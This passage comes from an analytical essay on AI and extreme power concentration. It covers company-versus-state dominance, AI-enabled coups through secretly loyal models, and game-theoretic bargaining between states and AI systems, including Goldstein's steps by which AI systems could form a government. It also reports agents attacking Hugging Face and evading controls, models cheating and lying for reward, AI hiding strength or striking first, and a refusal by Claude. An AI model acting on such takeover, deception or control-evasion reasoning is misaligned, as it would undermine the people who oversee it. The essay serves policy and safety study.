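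Narrow goals are only partly reassuring because, as Aguirre argued, power helps with almost any goal. The July agents pursued a test score far beyond the bounds of the test. A more capable system might try to secure its own computers in pursuit of a similarly narrow goal.

Even a system that secured them would not automatically have political power. The Conficker worm copied itself to millions of computers from late 2008. Hundreds of thousands were still infected years after companies and researchers joined forces to remove it, but the worm never governed anyone. An AI system could do much more with so many computers, but to get people to follow its decisions, it would also have to offer them something they needed or threaten something they could not protect.

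## Whether AI companies or rulers would hold the power instead

An AI system that obeys its owner adds to its owner's power. If it can break into any network or direct a fleet of drones, so can whoever gives it orders. Most people could then lose their influence, and many states could lose their independence, without any AI system holding power itself. The executives of a leading AI company or the heads of a few governments might hold it instead.

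### How a company could overpower a state

Ajeya Cotra's argument in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) starts with defence. She expects governments to need AI for protection against AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already use AI to find and repair weaknesses that someone else's AI could exploit. Auditors may come to need it to counter automated fraud, and every army may come to need it to defend against other armies' AI.

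This dependence would be less dangerous if several companies could supply equally good AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. But Cotra argues that in an intelligence explosion a gap of a few months could become enormous, because AI would improve so much each month. If the leader is three months ahead when AI research starts to run ten times as fast as before, its lead equals two and a half years of progress at the old speed. At twice the old speed, roughly what METR found at Anthropic, the lead equals only six months.

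People in the field also expect a lead of about three months. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked an audience of about a hundred how far ahead a company would be once it had fully automated its AI research. Some 40% of the audience worked for leading AI companies. The typical answer was three months, and the audience expected the company to give up only one of those months for safety. This was a show of hands at a talk, so it is evidence of little beyond what insiders believe.

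Governments might then have no defence against the leading company's AI except that same AI. Cotra describes two ways the company could exploit this. It could sell governments a model that obeys the company's chief executive instead of the chain of command, which would be like staffing the police and the army with foreign agents. Or it could keep its best model to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

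Building weapons looks harder for a company than supplying the government with a disloyal model. Weapons require materials, factories and tests as well as a design, and police could raid the company before they were ready. A disloyal model needs no factory, because the government would install it. But the plan would work only if the government relied on one supplier and could not tell whose instructions the model followed.

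A government that saw the danger in time could take over the company first. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thinks partial or full nationalisation is much more likely, with the executive branch deciding what values companies train into their models and when they may release them. The state would then be safe from the company, but the president would hold much of the power that Cotra fears a chief executive could gain.

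Cotra suggests two remedies. One is to require companies to sell to anyone whatever models they use internally, so that they can't keep a secret lead. The other is to require companies to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive from secretly training models to do otherwise. An outside body would have to check compliance with both. Under the first rule, criminals could also buy a model that is good at hacking, unless the company could vet its buyers. Cotra is less keen on keeping several companies evenly matched, because a close race leaves them less time to make their systems safe.

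### How quickly a company could outgrow everyone else

A company might also become dominant through growth alone. No company today earns as much as 1% of world output, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. If one reached 1%, it would produce 1 unit for every 99 that the rest of the world produces. If its annual growth factor were then three times the rest of the world's, that ratio would triple every year.

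| Years | Company's output for every 99 units elsewhere | Company's share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 3 | 3% |
| 2 | 9 | 8% |
| 3 | 27 | 21% |
| 4 | 81 | 45% |
| 5 | 243 | 71% |

The company reaches half of world output when 3ᵗ = 99, so t = ln 99 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years.

"Three times as fast" here means that if the rest of the world grows by 3% in a year, the company has to grow by 209%. A company that grew by 9% a year, three times as fast in the everyday sense, would need about 81 years.

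Shortages of electricity and chips would probably slow the company first, because power stations and chip factories take years to build. Other firms also own most of what it needs. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. These suppliers could demand a large share of the company's income.

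Falling prices would slow it too. If the company sells ten times as much AI work at a tenth of the price, its revenue stays the same. Its customers become more productive, which raises output elsewhere. If the rest of the world doubled its output in a year, the company would have to grow sixfold to keep the ratio tripling.

If the company's advantage halves each year for such reasons, the ratio grows by 200% in the first year, 100% in the second, 50% in the third and so on. Its share of world output then levels off at about 13%, which is still more than that of any country except the United States and China.

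A company that accounted for half of world output would not be a ruler for that reason alone, since it would hold its property under some state's law and a government could tax or seize it. But a government that drew most of its revenue from one company would find it hard to do either, because the directors could withhold that revenue, as workers once could withhold their labor.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies what rapid AI progress would mean for society, says in *AGI and World Government* that how far a lead would carry an AI project depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and how little the project relies on outsiders. The company in the example has fast, lasting AI improvement but relies heavily on outsiders.

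A lead would last longer if the leader could stop others from following. Forethought has examined one way to do this, a system of satellites that would keep everyone else out of space by shooting down rivals' rockets as they take off. It estimates the cost at $150 billion to $390 billion and gives about a 5% chance that a head start in space would let someone dominate everyone else. A private company might build the satellites, but shooting down another country's rockets is an act of war, and a company would be very unlikely to risk that without a state's support.

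### Why presidents look likelier than chief executives

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published under a pseudonym in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers have solved the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

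Someone who thinks there is an even chance that both assumptions will hold should lower the probability of this danger from 23% to about 11.5%. They would then have to consider separately what happens if superintelligence arrives and does not obey.

Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. Their share is smaller mainly because a company's own government can see the company gaining power and step in.

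That reasoning fits how coups work. A president already commands the army and the police and can have AI installed in both through ordinary purchasing, while a company's chief executive starts with control of neither. If the two work together, the company provides the best AI systems, and the president provides legal cover and calls off investigations. An autocrat faces fewer courts and rivals at home, so his main difficulty is getting ahead of other countries.

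Other work by Forethought casts some doubt on the autocracy route, because it puts America's advantage over China in AI compute at about nine to one. But Forethought warns that China could erase much of the American lead overnight by stealing models or copying the methods behind them. The estimate also covers the rest of the century, which is long enough for the balance in compute to change.

Nonplus acknowledges that the ranges are wide. The figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and small changes in those inputs can change the result a lot. For example (this is not nonplus's model), if an outcome needs five steps and each has a 75% chance, the chance of all five is 24%. At 65% a step it is 12%, and at 85% it is 44%. Nobody has a record of past superintelligences to show which input is right. The ranking of governments above companies is therefore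 more useful than the 23% figure, because readers can examine the reason for it.

It may also be hard to tell when such a concentration has happened. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described a version without a coup. In her scenario, Americans still vote, the candidate who offers the nicest benefits wins, and most people are content because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes.

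When a head of government takes control, AI has strengthened the state only if parliament and the courts can still reverse his decisions. Otherwise, he holds the power personally and merely acts in the state's name.

### Coups carried out with AI

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve everyone. Or senior people in an AI project or a government could keep the best systems for themselves and use them to develop weapons, plan strategy and hack opponents until they were ready to act.

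Secret loyalty is the route to power best suited to a company insider, because it requires no political office. An engineer with access to training might teach a model to favour him in a crisis, and a model that helps to build its successors might pass the loyalty on. An army could then install one of these models without knowing about the loyalty. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* adds that a hostile government might gain the loyalty of another country's military AI.

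Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to audit their systems for secret loyalties and to share the most advanced ones with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. These measures would help against a coup by an engineer or a chief executive, but less against one by the head of the government that applies them.

Nuclear weapons have posed a similar problem for decades, because they too give a few people control of overwhelming force. In October 2026 Stefan Torges of Forethought used them as a model for three kinds of safeguard for automated armies. Cryptographic codes can ensure that the force acts only on genuine orders. Limits on how much of the force any one command post can reach keep a single break-in from compromising all of it. Requiring more than one person to approve an attack provides a check on the commander.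 Torges expects commanders to welcome the codes and the limits, because these protect their control. They often resist the approval rule, which usually needs their agreement. A head of government therefore has the least reason to adopt the safeguard that would do most to prevent a coup from the top.

AI systems could themselves provide a check by refusing illegal orders, which is close to what Cotra proposes. Forethought's *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* describes a case where this is difficult. A general orders his automated corps to occupy Washington. He shows the AI that runs the corps a memorandum from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch. The AI judges the legal reasoning unsound, but does not know that the head of that office is an associate of the general. Obeying may help a coup, but refusing would put the AI's own reading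 of the law above that of an official legal body.

A country that wants an AI system to refuse orders to carry out a coup has to accept that the system can veto its generals. Whoever trains the system decides how it interprets the law, so part of the power to stop a coup passes from officers to a developer. The people who wrote the training rules could abuse that power, but others could at least read and debate the rules beforehand, which they can't do with an officer's conscience.

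### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over contract terms is the best evidence on whether governments can control AI companies. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

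The talks failed, and on 3 March 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, barred Anthropic's products from the supply chain of the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. He relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

In August a federal court in California struck down the order under the first law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a security system. A permanent injunction still blocks that order. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

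On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the order under the second law by two votes to one. That law covers risks from "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains, and the majority held that the supplier need not intend harm. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at an agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would breach Claude's terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that lives might be lost if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent. By 13 November Anthropic had challenged the ruling, but the order remained in force.

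The state won on the issue that mattered most to the Pentagon, since Hegseth can keep Claude out of the department's contracts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government could use the same law against other American suppliers whose restrictions hinder it. Any AI company that sells to the military now has reason to hesitate before setting conditions.

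Yet the order only excludes Anthropic and does not make the company train a version of Claude without the restrictions. The Pentagon could exclude one supplier because others sell comparable models. In Cotra's scenario, one company would be years ahead, so excluding it would leave the military with inferior AI, and the threat of exclusion would be much weaker. The court's reasoning also partly supports her. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery, but the majority still found that the company could influence it through training and updates.

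The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* concludes from the dispute that no productive and predictable balance exists between AI firms and the American state. It adds that the leading companies understand their technology better than regulators do, so a government might have the legal power to act but not know when to use it.

### Binding powers, promises and pauses

Governments took several other steps in 2026, some after OpenAI's agents had attacked outside organisations. Few of these steps could force a company to do anything it did not want to.

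| Measure | Position in autumn 2026 | What it can force a company to do |
|---|---|---|
| US order against Anthropic | In force, under challenge | Stay out of the department's contracts |
| EU powers over general-purpose AI models | Available since August | Hand over information, limit or withdraw a model in the EU, pay fines |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry | Open | Provide documents and testimony |
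| White House accord | Signed in September | Nothing |
| US-China dialogue | Announced in September | Nothing |
| Ban on superintelligence | A demand in Congress | Nothing unless it becomes law |

The EU has the broadest powers over AI companies. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict a model or take it off the European market. But it cannot shut down computers in the United States, so these powers would do little to constrain a company that kept its best model there for its own use.

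An official confirmed to Reuters that the FTC inquiry covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The agency can demand evidence, but it normally needs a settlement or a successful case to change what a company does. In the White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

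The US-China dialogue, which the two governments agreed on after a summit in September, includes a channel for reporting AI incidents. It commits them to talk but puts no duty on companies. A ban on superintelligence would be much stronger. Common Dreams reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari called for one in November, along with an urgent pause in advanced AI development. A ban would have to pass both houses of Congress, and would then need either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

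The companies chose the pauses of 2026 themselves and could also choose to resume. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it paused work on its most capable models after another agent got around its controls, and it shelved the release of a new model. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused because of its own safety failures, although Forethought calls its pauses "forced".

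Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that companies must slow the pace at which they improve AI, and the heads of other companies agreed. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) replied that the companies had since released several stronger models, and advised people to ignore whatever they say about risk. That advice goes too far, because Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast, so new releases alone don't show that he broke his word. But the complaint does show that the promise is vague, since nobody outside the companies can say what pace would break it.

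Governments could require AI companies to slow down, but American officials hesitate partly because they fear losing to China. Forethought argues that the United States could give up part of its advantage for the sake of safety and still keep up. It estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If that is right, the state's weak control over AI companies is more a choice than a necessity. However, the argument depends on keeping American models secret, and Forethought itself says the companies are not on track to protect them from a foreign government's spies.

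### Whether human command would last

Some writers think that even if a president or chief executive ended up in command, AI systems would eventually hold the power themselves. The main reason is competition, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to push aside decision-makers at every level who resist handing work to AI. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" wrote more cheerfully that organisations of every kind end up giving more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goal.

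The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Being Against Handoverism*, which is about planning to let AI systems take charge. Mowshowitz thinks the companies have no workable alternative. Not building superintelligence is the only plan he knows of that would avoid a handover without being as bad or worse.

A small group would also be unable to check most of what its AI agents did. Suppose 25 people command a billion agents, or 40 million each, and each agent makes one decision a day. A ruler who spent eight hours a day reviewing decisions, at one second each, would get through 28,800, less than a thousandth of the decisions made by his own agents. He could have other AI systems check the rest, but he would then have to trust those systems.

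Paul Christiano, who used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency, thinks they may not deserve that trust. In Christiano (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He argues that training rewards high scores, and that models increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. His estimate is also a judgement, and it can't simply be added to nonplus's 23%, which applies only if this problem has been solved.

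Cotra also suggests that American and Chinese military AI systems might cooperate against both governments, even without sharing a goal, if developers train them in similar ways and both turn out badly misaligned.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* instead expects the harm to come from governments, criminals and other people who use AI as a tool. It finds little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition, even in the attack on Hugging Face. Its two writers say they have no special expertise in AI. They may be right about volition, but that wouldn't settle who would hold power, because a ruler loses command of a system he can't correct, whether or not it wants anything.

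Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, thinks people should keep control and that AI systems could help by monitoring other AI systems. The monitoring systems would have to stay ahead of any that misbehaved. According to Mowshowitz, this requires a cap on the pace of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set one.

Human command over AI might be most stable under a single ruler with no rivals. The argument from competition applies to rulers who have rivals, whereas he could keep his AI systems weaker than they might be and take years to test each new one. He would also be almost impossible to remove if, as Stead and Hobbs fear, loyal AI systems had replaced the generals and senior officials who might turn against him. Nearly all humans may therefore fare worse under this arrangement than under most others, even though it best protects human command over AI.

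Stead and Hobbs also note that change has often come when a leader died. A ruler could train AI systems to keep enforcing his wishes after his death. The systems would be perfectly obedient to him, but no living person could stop or redirect them, so in practice they would have the final say.

A ruler who seized power with the help of AI systems would also struggle to find out whether he controlled them. A system with aims of its own might obey him for as long as it needed his data centres and legal authority, so obedience alone would not show that he did. By then he would have replaced many of the people who might have helped him find out.

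## How states and AI systems might bargain or fight

An AI system that obeyed a ruler only because it needed his data centres would, in effect, be bargaining with him. As of 2026, no AI system in the published record has both lasting goals of its own and the means to hold out against a state. If AI systems did have such goals, and power comparable to a state's, each side would have to choose between sharing resources with the other and trying to defeat it. Political scientists have long studied how states make the same choice, and their models help show when it would lead to war.

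### Why a deal is usually possible

War destroys things that both sides want, so they can usually find some division that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of two players who can split $100 if they agree on how. Either can instead start a fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

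Suppose a state and a group of AI systems dispute something worth 1 in total, such as the world's computing power. The state would win a war with probability p, and the winner would take everything. Whoever wins, the state would lose c1 from the fighting and the AI systems would lose c2. On average, war is worth p − c1 to the state and 1 − p − c2 to the AI systems. Both sides prefer a split to war if it gives the state more than p − c1 and less than p + c2. If p is 0.7 and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting, both prefer any split that gives the state between 0.6 and 0.8.

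The width of this range is c1 + c2, so the more destructive a war would be, the more deals both sides would accept. Fearon assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that they can divide whatever they dispute. He thinks the second assumption is rarely a problem, since people can pay each other compensation or take turns. Mafia bosses, for example, have used lotteries to divide construction contracts among families.

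A state can make a deal that avoids war and still lose power. If p fell to 0.2, the state could get no more than 0.3 without a fight. Power could pass from states to AI systems through a series of peaceful concessions, each sensible for a government that expected to lose a war.

### When power shifts too fast

Suppose the two sides now face each other for two periods, and what they dispute is worth 1 in each. If they go to war, each side loses 0.1 once, and the winner keeps the disputed good for both periods. The state has a 70% chance of winning a war in the first period, so fighting then is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to it.

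Under peace, the state can get at most the whole of the first period, worth 1, plus whatever the AI systems will concede in the second. If p falls to 0.3 by then, they will concede up to 0.4, so peace is worth up to 1.4. If p falls to 0.1, they will concede at most 0.2, so peace is worth at most 1.2 and the state does better to fight now.

In principle, there is a better deal than war. The state could take 1.35 and leave the AI systems 0.65, which is more than the 0.5 that a war now is worth to them. But the state can't receive more than 1 in the first period, so the AI systems would have to hand over the other 0.35 in the second. By then they could get 0.8 by fighting, and the state has no reason to believe they would settle for 0.65. Fearon points out that a shift in power is not enough to explain a war, because the rising side has good reason to offer concessions while it is weak. The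 war happens because nobody can make the rising side's promises binding.

The speed of the shift in power matters as much as its size. If the same stretch of time is divided into four stages worth 0.5 each, and p falls from 0.7 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, then 1.5 is left to share after the first stage. The AI systems could get 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.1 = 0.65 by fighting then, so they would accept a deal that leaves the state up to 0.85. Adding the 0.5 from the first stage, peace is worth up to 1.35 to the state.

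| How the state's chance of winning falls | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can offer | State's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.7 to 0.3 in one step | 1.3 | 1.4 | Can accept a deal |
| From 0.7 to 0.1 in one step | 1.3 | 1.2 | Fights now |
| From 0.7 to 0.1 in three steps | 1.3 | 1.35 | Can accept a deal |

Powell (2006) found the same pattern in a range of conflicts between states, where large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down. But slow shifts don't guarantee peace. The figures for peace in the table assume that the AI systems concede the most they are willing to. If they conceded as little as possible after a fall to 0.3, the state would get only 1.2 in total and would rather fight.

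A state can fight AI systems without going to war by switching them off while they are weak, and it loses little by doing so. An AI system that was gaining power and understood this would have a reason to strike first or hide its strength.

### Why AI systems would be hard to bargain with

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies Fearon's model to AI systems with roughly human abilities. He concludes that war would be a serious danger even if both sides acted rationally, and names poor information, power shifts and missing focal points as the main causes.

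Information matters because each side bargains on its own estimate of p, the state's chance of winning. Suppose again that each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. A state that puts p at 80% won't accept less than 0.7. If the AI systems put p at 50%, they won't offer more than 0.6, so the two sides can't reach a deal. This happens whenever the state's estimate of p exceeds the AI systems' estimate by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

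Goldstein gives many reasons to expect states and AI systems to disagree about who would win a war. Nobody has fought a war against AI systems, and there is no way to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning one. Developers can't fully explain how their models reach decisions, and models may use surprising strategies in conditions unlike those of their tests. AI systems and people may also draw different conclusions from the same data. Some officials might refuse to believe that software could defeat them, and anyone certain of winning has little reason to bargain.

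States and AI systems could in principle compare evidence until they agreed, but by Fearon's argument each has an incentive to bluff. AI systems would also face the problem that proving a capability can destroy it. For example, a system that proved it could shut down a power grid would show engineers which weakness to repair.

Goldstein expects AI systems to keep getting stronger because developers can improve models fairly predictably by spending more on data and compute. Some abilities have also seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, although Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Goldstein worries most about an intelligence explosion, which would shift power abruptly, like the one-step fall from 0.7 to 0.1.

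States and AI systems would bargain over some things that are themselves sources of power, such as an off-switch, which makes AI systems weaker, or a right to improve themselves, which makes them stronger. States have the same problem with territory such as the Golan Heights, the high ground that Israel captured from Syria in 1967, because whoever holds it has an advantage in the next war. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, since even a limited right shifts some power. But the example with four stages suggests limiting the speed of self-improvement. A state can accept a series of small shifts that it would fight to prevent if they came all at once, though it ends up just as weak.

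A focal point is an option that stands out clearly enough for people to settle on it without discussion. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that warring states rely on focal points to limit the fighting, for instance by stopping at a shoreline or not using gas. Goldstein illustrates the choice between limited and total war with a simple game. If both sides choose limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one side chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a side can expect to do better by choosing limited war only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

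States often spare an enemy's civilians because they want the enemy to spare their own. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or land, but they would still have something to lose because they need data centres, which may stand inside human cities. But it is hard to say how many servers a government should spare in return for AI systems sparing a town.

Goldstein presents missing focal points mainly as a reason for a war to escalate. They may make war less likely to start, because a side that expects total war expects greater losses and will therefore accept a wider range of deals. Power shifts are a more serious cause of war, since they can lead to it even when each side knows exactly how strong both are.

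### How AI systems might form a government

AI systems could fight a state only if they could act together, or if a single system were powerful enough alone. Goldstein describes how cooperation might grow into a government:

1. AI systems take small joint actions, such as strikes at companies that use AI workers.
2. They pool resources for projects that benefit all of them, such as research into AI capabilities.
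3. They make collective decisions by combining their preferences, perhaps through online polls.
4. They set up police forces to protect one another from hostile people and rogue AI systems. These forces grow until they can resist a small state.
5. They tax other AI systems and use the threat of force to collect.

AI systems could hold common funds in cryptocurrency and use cyberattacks to punish those that refused to cooperate. A very large corporation run by AI systems might gain similar power without calling itself a government. Goldstein adds that AI systems could fight a guerrilla or civil war without a government, and that they might take over a weak state if they won a war there.

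The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had already done something like the second step by sharing tools, though only to raise a test score. A strike would be harder to organise because a company can replace a striking model with another developer's, perhaps within days, so several different models would have to support it. Copies of a single model would stay united more easily. If they all have the same goal, none of them gains by leaving the others to carry the strike, a problem that often weakens human strikes.

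The later steps are much more doubtful. Running a police force and collecting taxes require money and equipment that people can still withhold. Both would also be hard to hide, and a government that saw AI systems building a police force would have a strong reason to attack before the force grew. An AI government therefore seems most likely to arise where the state is too weak to prevent it or where people choose to allow it.

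### Slowing AI, admitting it or giving it a state

Goldstein's proposals follow from his three causes. To prevent sudden power shifts, he suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities and stopping AI systems from improving other AI systems. In the two-period example, a deal remains possible as long as p stays above 0.2 in the second period. A cap therefore only has to stop AI systems from overtaking the state in one leap, and need not keep them weak forever. But a cap in one country would not restrain AI systems in another, and rival governments would each worry that the others were cheating.

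To improve information, he wants better tests of military capabilities, more research into how models work, and war games. These measures would also help with a cap, since limiting capabilities requires measuring them.

Another proposal is to make AI systems citizens of existing states, with some political and legal rights, so that they identify with those states rather than with one another. Goldstein hopes this would also extend the "democratic peace", the finding that democracies almost never go to war with each other. That finding comes entirely from human democracies. One common explanation is that voters are reluctant to start wars in which they may die, which might not apply to AI voters with backup copies.

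Goldstein also considers a separate state for AI systems, possibly in Antarctica. A border would give both sides a focal point, and a war over it might stay limited. Where no natural focal point exists, he suggests creating one, as the physicist Leo Szilard proposed in 1955 for nuclear war. Governments could publish a "price list" showing which computing cluster they would destroy if a given human city were destroyed.

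A state of their own would also give AI systems computers that no human police force could reach, which is the kind of power shift Goldstein warns about. Putting that state in Antarctica would slow the shift, since Antarctica has no chip factories and everything would have to arrive by ship or plane. The proposal also fits badly with another of his ideas, building AI systems in many different designs so that they struggle to coordinate, because a shared government would give them practice at coordinating. Of all these proposals, slowing AI down is the best supported by the model, but it also depends most on agreement among rival states.

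### Trade as an alternative to war

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that changing the law could make peace more attractive even if AI systems kept goals that conflict with people's. They consider systems of "moderate" power, which people can't reliably control but which can't reliably overpower humanity.

Under present law an AI system is property. Its owner may delete or retrain it, and if it resists, the police and eventually the army would take the owner's side. A company gains by replacing a system that doesn't do what it wants, while everyone shares the risk that the system will fight back. Such a system would therefore have a reason to disempower not only the company but anyone who might help it. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs, the humans' first:

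| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **Humans leave AI systems alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whether the other side attacks (1,000 instead of nothing) or not (5,000 instead of 3,000). So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. This result depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact size.

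Threatening AI systems with punishment would not help, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A right not to be deleted might help a little. If such a right gives AI systems a payoff of 1,500 when they obey and leaves humans with 3,500, AI systems would rather obey than fight for 1,000, and humans would rather use them than leave them alone for 3,000. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of this right can work, because humans would have to keep more than 3,000 and AI systems would have to receive more than 1,000, which adds up to more than 3,999. The right also reduces what humans get, so AI systems would expect them to withdraw it one day.

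Salib and Goldstein propose the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI system might then design a vaccine in exchange for some computing time to use as it liked. A court could enforce that contract, whereas it could never enforce a promise not to wage war, because the winner of such a war could abolish the court. Each trade is worth only 3 to each side, but they can repeat it indefinitely, while an attack ends the trading for good. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking:

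| | AI systems attack | AI systems trade |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **Humans trade** | 0 / 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

The evidence offered for the argument comes from studies of people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace.

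### Whether trade would pay better than war

Mutual attack remains a stable outcome in the new game, so Salib and Goldstein overstate the case when they write that cooperation "dominates." If one side attacks, the other gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trading. The rights create a game in which peace is best for sides that trust each other. Suppose each side must choose permanently between attack and trade, and lasting trade is worth 6,000. Trading is then the better choice only if the other side is more than 50% likely to trade. If lasting trade is worth 9,000, that threshold falls to 20%. Larger gains from trade therefore reduce the trust that peace requires without eliminating the need for it.

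The game also leaves out discounting, the usual tendency to value a gain less the longer one has to wait for it. Salib and Goldstein think that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. That is wrong if the discount is large enough, because no number of trades would then suffice. If each trade is worth only d times as much as the one before it, an endless series is worth 3 / (1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only when d is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, this requires both sides to discount gains a year away by no more than about 20%. A patient government might meet that condition, but an AI system that expected its developer to replace it within months would not. More frequent or more valuable trades would make the condition easier to meet.

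A more important assumption in the game is that peace brings new gains with every trade, while the winner of a war gets 5,000 once. But an AI system that had defeated humanity would own the power stations and chip factories, and could go on using them. Peace would be better for the system only if it gained more from people's work than it lost by letting them keep their share of the world's resources.

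Salib and Goldstein's best answer is comparative advantage, the principle that it can be worth hiring someone who is worse than you at a job if your own time is worth more elsewhere. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300 to do it. An AI system that was short of chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better itself. People could keep this advantage even as AI systems become more capable.

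They concede that it depends on what the AI system is short of. People don't need AI chips to live, but they do need energy. An AI system short of energy would do best to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Electricity is already one of the main limits on new data centres, so this case can't be set aside. Comparative advantage is a reason to trade with people instead of ignoring them, but a weaker reason to trade with them instead of taking their land and power stations by force.

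### Whether rights would make AI systems stronger

AI systems with contract and property rights could buy computing power, hire people and save money. These rights are meant to keep the peace, but they might threaten it by speeding up the shift of power to AI systems. Salib and Goldstein think this danger is smaller than it looks, and expect the rights to do more good than harm wherever they make any difference. An AI system with property would also have something to lose, so the law could deter it with fines, including for seeking too much power.

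The two-period example helps show when they would be right. Let p fall from 0.7 to 0.1 again, and suppose that trade adds 0.5 to the second period's value. If the extra 0.5 exists only while both sides cooperate, the AI systems could still get at most 0.8 by fighting in the second period, which leaves up to 0.7 for the state. Peace is then worth up to 1.7 to the state, more than the 1.3 it would get by fighting now, so it has no reason to fight. If the extra 0.5 comes from factories that the AI systems could run alone, fighting in the second period would be worth 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.25 to them, which leaves at most 0.25 for the state. Peace would then be worth up to 1.25 to the state, slightly less than fighting now.

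Rights therefore make peace safer when people remain essential to what the trade produces. When the trade mostly builds up equipment that AI systems can use without people, it may not prevent a war, and it could cause one if it also makes p fall further than it otherwise would. Fines don't solve this, because a state can collect them only while it is strong enough to enforce them.

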